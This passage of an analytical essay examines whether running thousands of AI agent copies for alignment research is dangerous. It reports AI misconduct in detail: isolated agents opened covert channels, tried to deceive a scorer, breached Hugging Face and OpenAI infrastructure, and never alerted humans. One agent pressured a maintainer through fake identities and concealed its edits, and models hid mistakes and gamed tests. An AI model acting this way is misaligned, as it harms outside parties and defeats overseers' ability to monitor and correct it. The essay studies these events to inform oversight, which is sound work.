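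The essay concedes that the plan would be deeply irresponsible, with a worryingly high chance of disaster, and claims only that failure isn't more than 90% likely. A developer needs a much stronger claim to justify a research deployment.

### More copies or longer runs?

Some people who favour using many copies reply that critics are worried about the wrong quantity. They distinguish the total computation a developer uses to run its models from the computation that happens before people can read or correct the work. Letting models work longer without review seems clearly more dangerous. They argue that increasing total computation adds much more usefulness for the same added danger. On this view, a thousand copies whose every step people can follow would be safer than one copy that works alone for months and returns with a finished theory.

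If copies become more likely to misbehave the longer they run, the same amount of work can cause more incidents when fewer copies do it. Suppose a copy's chance of causing an incident at any moment is proportional to how long it has been running. One copy that works for ten days then causes ten times as many incidents, on average, as ten copies that work for one day each. If the chance stays constant, both arrangements cause the same number on average.

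OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some evidence that long runs bring new problems. It describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding monitoring of whole runs. If the objection is right, we should expect failures that short tests miss. But the longer runs also gave the model more time to misbehave, so these failures don't show that its rate of misbehaviour rose.

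The reply is weaker as a defence of very large deployments. Even if each run is short, going from ten copies to 10,000 multiplies the expected number of incidents by a thousand but probably multiplies the research by less. If the parallel returns exponent is 0.5, a thousand times as many copies do only about 32 times as much research, so the expected number of incidents per unit of research rises about 32-fold. The argument that extra copies are worth the added risk therefore holds only if the research divides well among them, which is true of only some alignment research.

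Adding copies can also lengthen the time each copy works between checks. If a single reviewer checks one copy per hour, each of 100 copies works for 100 hours between checks, while each of 10,000 copies works for 10,000 hours, or more than a year. To avoid this, the developer has to hire reviewers as fast as it adds copies, or rely on AI monitors that may share the copies' faults.

Short runs can also add up to a long one if each copy starts from notes the last one left. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said models often followed instructions to hide mistakes. A developer that restarts its copies every day but keeps their notes may therefore gain much less safety than it expects.

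The objection is more convincing as advice about how to use a given amount of computation. Short runs that people review separately look safer than long, unsupervised ones, at least for work that can be done in short pieces. But the objection doesn't show that the total amount of computation can safely grow without limit.

### What developers' safety documents assess

OpenAI's published frameworks mostly assess a model or a training run. The *Preparedness Framework* sets risk thresholds for models, and the company won't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight.

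A model's assessment can cover many copies working together. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers intend to test models in ways that don't underestimate their full capabilities. If a developer plans to run thousands of copies as a team, testing only single copies could underestimate what the model can do.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes, and many copies may attempt tasks at once during a run, so an assessment of the run can cover a large group of copies. But the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How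 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They therefore don't cover copies deployed to do research, although some of the safeguards, such as live monitoring that can automatically pause a run before it does harm, would suit that use.

OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage, the company checks whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their test environments or communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. These tests are relevant to the objection from scale because much of the case for treating copies as separate depends on whether they are actually isolated from each other.

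OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine its safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will concentrate on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the four claims they will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim covers everything the copies have done inside the company, so checking it comes much closer to assessing a whole deployment than testing one copy does.

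If 10,000 copies ran for 17 weeks and Apollo could be sure that none had attempted subversion, the rate of attempts would probably be below one per 57,000 agent-weeks. But 100,000 copies running for the same period could still make 30 attempts. Apollo also has to show that it would have noticed any attempts, so it also claims that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The incidents OpenAI has disclosed don't allow such a calculation. Its reporting rules cover unapproved coordination between AI systems, but the company said its six reports from September 2026 did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many agent-weeks those incidents occurred over, since 80 in a million agent-weeks would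 be a much lower rate than 80 in a thousand. One would also need to know how serious each incident was.

Counting failed attempts would improve these estimates. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi writes that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if someone prevents it or the model strategically abandons it. He had not seen this idea in OpenAI's guidelines. If 99 of every 100 attempts fail, a developer that counts them has about a hundred times as many events from which to estimate the rate, and learns about the problem before an attempt succeeds.

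A developer could extend its model-level safety cases to research deployments by stating the maximum number of copies each case covers, what permissions they have, and how they are connected. The developer would then need a new review before raising that number tenfold or connecting separate teams of copies, just as OpenAI now requires a review before moving a model from research to internal use.

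## What has been observed when many agents run together

The case that large groups of copies are dangerous has rested mostly on calculations with made-up inputs. In July 2026, a large group caused harm. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The incident is the best available test of whether having many agents is dangerous in itself.

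Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that the investigators noticed only later, and they worry that it exaggerated how well the agents had coordinated. The basic counts are more reliable than the detailed accounts of what the agents were trying to do.

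### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work.

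Some of the 898 tasks were probably unintentionally impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model OpenAI has tested. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and many searched a shared repository they were allowed to install software from. The repository didn't keep its users' activity separate, so the agents noticed that others were using it too.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help on an improvised message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

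Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Much of what they did over the next few days was an attempt to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

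The agents organised themselves. One with a large budget became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents also invented personal mailboxes, named owners for shared files, and let others veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically.

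These rules often worked, but not always. In one case an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

Some agents gave up their chance of success to help the rest. Coordinators had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that could end the volunteers' runs. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with a large budget hesitated and then agreed, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero.

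### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files.

About 20% of the agents on the board were already taking part in the attack in some way, and the share rose rapidly after this discovery. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

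The attack lost most of its agents early on 12 July, when a large fraction stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that did so during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
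|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help their peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they shared a goal and someone had found a promising way to reach it. The group's influence also played a part, but agents gave it as a reason less often, and it was mixed with other motives. The agent Großmann quotes as noting that its peers were "doing it" also gave the impossibility of its task as a reason in the same statement.

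Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided not to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, an attempt to manipulate a person, and the second agent obeyed the veto.

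So the group restrained its members, but while they worked on a project that many of them knew was wrong. The group also seems to have replaced human authority for some agents, who raised their concerns on the board instead of with people. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

About 1,200 agents worked on a forbidden project without one of them trying to report it. This counts against relying on copies to report one another, a safeguard that defenders of large deployments often propose. The evidence isn't decisive, since the agents had no obvious way to reach a person and nobody had asked them to watch for misconduct. A developer could provide a reporting channel and train its models to use it, but it shouldn't assume that a larger group will contain a whistleblower.

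### Harmful conduct in 122 runs

Two weeks after the attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some of its test agents had acted against real people and organisations. The agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs.

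Most of these actions came from a single agent, a copy of Anthropic's Mythos 5, in one sustained effort to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

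The two incidents differed in several ways that could explain what happened:

| | OpenAI's evaluation | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Tens of thousands of agents | 122 runs |
| Communication | Over 70,000 messages and files | Public messages that one agent left for others |
| Model | Mostly one very persistent research model | Seven models, with 17 of the 19 actions by Mythos 5 |
| Access | OpenAI tried to block the internet, but agents got through | AISI allowed internet access |
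| Incentive from the task | Hard tasks, 22% of which no model had solved | A hard task, sometimes with faulty instructions |
| Agents or runs involved | About 700 agents in the attack | 10 runs |

One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. But the most serious conduct came from a single agent, so harmful behaviour doesn't require many agents.

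AISI isn't sure when the agent realized it was dealing with real people, or how strongly it believed the situation was part of the test. This matters for judging the agent's aims, but less for judging the risk, because the maintainer was real either way.

### Five possible causes

According to the objection from scale, the number of agents creates the danger. The Hugging Face incident involved a very large number of agents, but they were also built on capable models, communicated with each other, had access to outside systems and shared an incentive to cheat. Any of these factors could have been the main cause.

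#### Number

The number of agents running can't explain which of them misbehaved. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the main message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. These percentages give no sign that simply running alongside thousands of others makes an agent more likely to cause harm. They also don't show that agents behave better in large groups, because they measure different conduct on different tasks.

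The number of agents also seems to have mattered in other ways. With so many agents searching, it was more likely that at least one would find a way to communicate. Agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about it. The group was also large enough to contain many agents that were near the end of their budgets and willing to risk their own runs.

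Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest example concerns the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so a lone agent could never learn what happened next. Agents in the group left automatic alarms on the board that reported on the scorer to those still running.

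Here a group did something that no single copy could do, so tests of single copies would miss it. But it takes only two agents, one to submit its work and another to read the message. Having hundreds of agents made success more likely because they could make more attempts and give more help with each one. The example is therefore better evidence that groups differ from individuals than that thousands of agents differ from ten.

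During the period the investigators studied, the group never found a general way to get past the scorer, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

#### Communication

Established users of the board joined the attack at a far higher rate than the agents OpenAI launched as a whole. This suggests that communication was important, but selection could explain much of the difference. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were more likely than others to join an attack that promised to help them cheat.

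The course of the attack is better evidence. One agent asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials, and a second agent found some in response. The second agent later worked out how to make the servers disclose files, and others copied the method and built on it. Without communication, each agent would have had to make these discoveries itself. Some might have done so, but hundreds probably would not have done so on the same morning.

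Agents can affect one another without running at the same time. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. The agents in AISI's tests also reused what others had left behind. Limiting how many copies run at once may not prevent this if new copies inherit files from earlier ones.

OpenAI had also tried to keep the agents apart. Agents in training had started leaving one another notes in May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which wiped the notes. Experiments restarted on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. Dividing a large deployment into small isolated teams should reduce the risk that misconduct spreads, but only if the isolation holds against agents trying to get around it.

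#### The abilities and habits of each agent

Much of the danger was present in individual copies. A group of weak models could have exchanged 70,000 messages without breaking into Hugging Face. A few agents made most of the important discoveries, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps in the break-in to an instance of its research model. On 9 July, two agents independently gained control of the machines running their test environments.

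AISI's results also suggest that the choice of model affects how often agents take unsanctioned actions. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The models faced similar conditions, so the number of agents can't account for the difference. But later agents could reuse what an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs aren't independent.

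The same comparison isn't possible for the OpenAI incident. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, but OpenAI has not published how many copies of each it launched.

Training had also prepared the research model for this kind of behaviour, because OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when that tool wasn't available, and training reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

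This suggests that how copies communicate may depend partly on the model. Two developers using different models could run the same number of copies with the same tools, and only one group of copies might end up with a message board.

#### Access

In both incidents, agents could harm outsiders only because they reached the internet. AISI had allowed its agents internet access, while OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in the software repository to reach it. When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials the agents were using, some of the remaining agents noticed they had lost access and decided to wait. Others went back to attacking the repository inside OpenAI.

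The agents' access had more effect on who could get hurt than on whether they would cheat. Removing access is still one of the most useful things a developer can do, because it works whatever the agents' motives are. But capable agents may treat a restriction as another problem to solve.

#### A shared incentive

The evidence is strongest for the incentive from the task. Only 22% of ExploitGym's tasks have never been solved, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

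Some of this effect may come from time spent working rather than frustration. Agents given impossible tasks tend to work longer, and OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the board as they did more reasoning. A developer could separate the effects of time and frustration by giving some agents a solvable task with a large budget and others an impossible task with a small budget.

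The setup also made it unusually easy for the agents to share an incentive. They had different tasks but the same scorer, so one general way to fool it would help all of them. If each agent had faced a different scorer, they would have had less reason to pool their work.

One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested in response that the problem might simply be that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever evaluates it. That fits most of the motives in the table above and explains why agents that didn't seem hostile to people caused so much trouble.

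AISI found that agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Fixing impossible tasks therefore wouldn't remove the risk, though it would probably have prevented much of the Hugging Face incident.

The evidence suggests that the task gave agents a reason to cheat, and that training had made some of them unusually likely to do so. Communication turned their separate attempts into a joint one, and the large number of agents made it bigger and more ambitious. This judgement is based on two incidents. Nobody has seen the same events happen with only fifty agents, so the number of agents may have mattered more than this account suggests.

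### Is there a number at which danger begins?

Neither incident establishes how many copies are dangerous. If the danger is an agent attacking somebody outside the developer's control, one copy was enough in AISI's tests. If the danger is a sustained attack by hundreds of coordinated agents, tens of thousands of agents were enough under the conditions of the OpenAI incident, but the incident doesn't show whether a thousand would have been enough.

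After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives customers, instead of the lighter set-up OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The company describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and outsiders haven't confirmed them.

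If the result holds, changing agents' instructions and software can change the expected number of incidents as much as a hundredfold change in the number of agents, provided the agents act independently. The effect could be larger if misconduct spreads between agents, because fewer original incidents would also mean fewer chances for it to spread. Even for a single model, the number of copies at which danger begins would therefore depend on their instructions and software.

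Controlled comparisons could separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of communication between them better than incidents can, but only if they change one thing at a time. Großmann cites a study in which organisations of agents scored worse on ethics than single agents. That study changed number and structure together, so it can't show which was responsible. Chen and colleagues varied only whether agents could read one another's results, but they measured research, not harm.

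A more direct experiment could give 1,000 copies of a model the same set of hacking tasks on a simulated network. In one version, all the copies would work alone. In others, they would work in groups of 10, 100, or 1,000, with a message board for each group. The number of copies and the total agent-hours would stay the same, so any difference in results would have to come from which copies could communicate.

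Rerunning the groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand without message boards would show whether the boards mattered or something else about the arrangement did. To measure the effect of the number of agents, the researchers would then vary the total number of agents while keeping the groups the same size. They would also need both solvable and impossible tasks, since agents with solvable tasks might ignore the board at any group size.

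Even this experiment would be hard to interpret at the largest group size. It would include only one group of a thousand agents, and the outcome could depend on whether a single agent happened to become a good coordinator. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment many times to tell a real threshold from luck.

### From hacking tests to alignment research

Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents had been told to break into software, so breaking into a little more was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent studying sycophancy. OpenAI also says the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. A developer that ran its AI alignment researchers with those protections should expect far fewer such incidents.

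The behaviour that led to the attack began during ordinary office and research tasks, not hacking tasks. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the repository to get them. A few days later, another agent needed a file from a protein database and left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. Within a day, others were finding such notes and adding their own. An AI alignment researcher that can't get the data or computing power it needs would be in much the same position.

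Alignment experiments can create the same incentive. The nine agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, for example, gamed their scores. Nobody can promise that every alignment problem has a good solution, so some research tasks will be impossible without anyone knowing it. A developer could reduce the pressure to cheat by giving agents credit for a well-supported conclusion that a task can't be done. Agents may also be less tempted to cheat on open questions, which have no automatic score to game.

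Agents doing alignment research would also be harder to isolate than agents taking a test. ExploitGym's agents had no legitimate need to talk to one another, so any message on the board was a sign that something had gone wrong. Research agents do better when they share results, so a monitor would have to find a few harmful messages among a great many useful ones.

The agents' actions inside OpenAI are at least as relevant as their actions against Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal services. Agents that do alignment research would work close to the systems a company uses to train and test its models. Even without reaching the internet, they could corrupt the evidence about whether the next model is safe if they tampered with those systems to improve their scores.

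## Whether people can check what thousands of research agents produce

Research agents can also cause harm by wrongly assessing the safety of the next AI system. People would have to find the mistake before they deployed that system, but thousands of agents write far more than anyone can read.

### A trillion tokens a day

Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read, if a token counts as a word. At 1,000 tokens per second each, the agents would produce about a trillion (10^12) tokens a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 600,000 words, so 1,000 readers average about 86 million words a day, which Lermen rounds to 100 million (10^8). Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million by September 2030 if the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing power, which doubles every seven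 months.

The gap exists mainly because each agent writes far faster than a person can read, not because there are ten thousand agents. One agent that writes 1,000 tokens per second all day produces about 86 million tokens, as much as all thousand readers can read in a day. Even at 50 tokens per second, the speed in the 2023 calculation, a single agent would keep 50 people reading full-time. A developer that cut its deployment from 10,000 fast agents to ten would still need 10,000 readers.

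Scientists check research by concentrating on the claims that its conclusion depends on, rather than reading everything. A biologist who reviews a paper, for example, doesn't watch the months of laboratory work behind it. For research by AI agents, the useful measure of the checking required is therefore the number of claims that would change the safety assessment if they were false. Suppose an assessment depends on 200 such claims and each takes an expert 40 hours to check. Fifty experts could check them all in four weeks, however many agents did the research.

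Somebody has to draw up the list of 200, though, and they could leave out the item that matters. If the developer has an agent choose the most important papers, reviewers have less to read, but they have to trust the agent's choice.

Random checks can partly make up for people being unable to check every claim. If 1% of claims are wrong, checking 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, however many claims there are. But if only one claim in 10,000 is wrong, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding an error. Random checks can therefore show that a body of research is sloppy, but they are likely to miss a single fatal mistake. They also catch only errors that a reviewer would recognise. Lermen warns that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results hold up.

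### How honest agents could mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong safety assessment could survive extensive human checking even if no agent is scheming. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Making this assessment involves judgements that people are systematically bad at checking.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, and such errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
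4. The pieces of evidence share assumptions, so people who treat them as separate will be too confident.
5. Nobody can safely find out that the assessment was wrong by deploying the system and watching what happens.

The second premise concerns what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since people can recognise a picture of a bus without being able to define one. Deciding what a test shows about alignment is much harder to supervise. Developers can't test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much the results show about the powerful system.

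People misjudge such things too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues still expect AI errors to be harder to find. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the training will tend to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In time, agents may use arguments that people can't follow at all.

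The evidence for this third premise is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The premise is mostly a forecast, because nobody can count undetected errors.

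Carlsmith is more optimistic about the large part of alignment research that looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. His optimism seems justified for experiments like those that reduced ten known failures, because other researchers can repeat the tests. People's record with normal science is less reassuring about the final assessment, which depends on what those experiments imply about a more capable system that nobody has yet deployed.

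The fifth premise is one reason a good scientific record might not be enough. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments went against it, and the delay harmed nobody. A reader of Carlsmith's essay commented that capabilities researchers can recover from failure and try again, but alignment researchers might not be able to. Capabilities researchers can also use a simple measure of success, such as revenue. Lermen similarly argues that automation favours capabilities.

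The fifth premise is too strong for small steps in capability. OpenAI added monitoring to its model for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new failures. Developers can learn from a wrong assessment in this way as long as the system's misconduct is visible and the system is too weak to stop people from correcting it. Once either condition fails, they need to get the assessment right the first time.

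### Ten studies with the same flaw

To see how much the fourth premise matters, suppose ten studies all indicate that the next model is safe. Each would have a 10% chance of giving the same result if the model were unsafe.

If ten studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is 10^-10, or one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, that chance rises to 10%. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers all assume that a certain theory of how models take on personas is correct.

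Suppose people start out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model would pass every study. If the model passes ten unrelated studies, they should put the chance that it is unsafe at about one in ten billion, but if the ten studies share the same flaw, they should put it at one in eleven. Someone who mistakes studies with a shared flaw for unrelated ones will deploy a model that has a 9% chance of being unsafe and believe the chance is almost zero.

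Even a partial overlap greatly raises the chance that all ten studies mislead. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that affects all ten, and the rest of each study's 10% chance of misleading comes from unrelated problems, the chance that all ten mislead is about 1%. That is 100 million times higher than if the studies' flaws were independent. A thousand more studies with the same weakness would not bring the chance below 1%, just as the effective-number formula limits what a thousand similar copies can contribute.

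Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share weaknesses. Human reviewers share biases too, and human and AI researchers may use the same methods. Comparing studies in pairs won't find all of these links, because three or more studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. The links can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

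Larger deployments make it harder for people to check how studies relate to each other. Reviewers can discuss all 45 pairs among ten studies, but they would need software or AI help to look for links among the almost 500,000 pairs in a thousand studies. Still, a developer doesn't have to use every study its agents produce, and an assessment that depends on three well-understood experiments may be more trustworthy than one that cites a thousand.

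### What happened when code outran its reviewers

The best available evidence on how people respond to large amounts of AI work comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues normally review before they become part of the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

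The company reached its goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
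| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that the company merged into its code | 91% | 85% |

People did more careful reviewing in total after the increase, though these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number that received written human comments rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

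He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that the company didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a sign that something went wrong, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after the company merged one of their AI-written changes.

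This evidence is limited. A high merge rate is weaker evidence of good code once reviewers have become more lenient. Counting reversals and quick fixes misses defects that stay hidden for months and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which had adopted AI tools enthusiastically and paid for unlimited use.

The study supports the worry that people check a smaller share of the work when there is more of it, and the share fell after only a threefold increase. It also suggests that less human checking doesn't necessarily make the results obviously worse. That second finding applies poorly to safety assessments. Bad code often breaks something, and a developer can then reverse the change, but a wrong judgement about how a more capable system will behave may not cause any visible problem until people rely on it.

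### Automatic scores and formal proofs

Computers can reduce the load on reviewers by checking the results. When agents work on an outcome-gradable problem, people can check the test once and use it for thousands of attempts. The most important thing to verify is then that a high score means what people think it means. Adding agents doesn't increase the number of tests people have to verify this for, but it does mean that more agents are searching for ways around each test.

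This advantage shrinks if agents also design the tests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in a test affects all the later research that tries to score well on it. One flawed test used by a hundred projects may be more dangerous than that many mistaken results on separate tests.

Formal proofs allow a stronger kind of checking. A computer can verify each step of a proof written in a suitable language, however long the proof is, so people don't have to read the steps. Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to align superintelligence partly through mathematical theory, plans to automate such research heavily. It wrote in its announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, plan to automate this work even though they co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which is one of the main arguments against automation.

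Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a proof gives agents a clear measure of success. The agents' output could then grow enormously without adding much work for reviewers, because a million lines of proof may depend on a page of definitions and assumptions that people can read.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still face the difficulty of checking whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. Resolution says that its theories and proofs will be about simplified models, so even a formal proof will never justify full confidence. It aims to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely under certain assumptions, not that neural networks are safe, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Judging whether it is close enough would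 also be hard to supervise, but this approach would require far fewer such judgements than a thousand separate experiments.

### AI reviewers

The remaining option is to have AI systems check what people can't. They are already useful reviewers of research. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials at two conferences, in which 35.4% of theory-paper authors said AI feedback had revealed gaps that took more than an hour to fix. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct.

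AI reviewers also miss things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial of AI reviews at AAAI, a large AI conference. About 54% of respondents found the reviews useful, but 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed.

Extra AI reviewers would help most if they made different mistakes. In the study of *Nature* papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared mistakes directly by having AI judges choose the better of two chatbot replies. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

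The most capable judges were more accurate but had even more errors in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been unrelated, but it was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the vote was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than the average judge at 71%.

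These judges were choosing between two short replies, which is much easier than reviewing a safety assessment, so the exact figures may not apply to such reviews. But other researchers have found the same pattern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong on the same cases.

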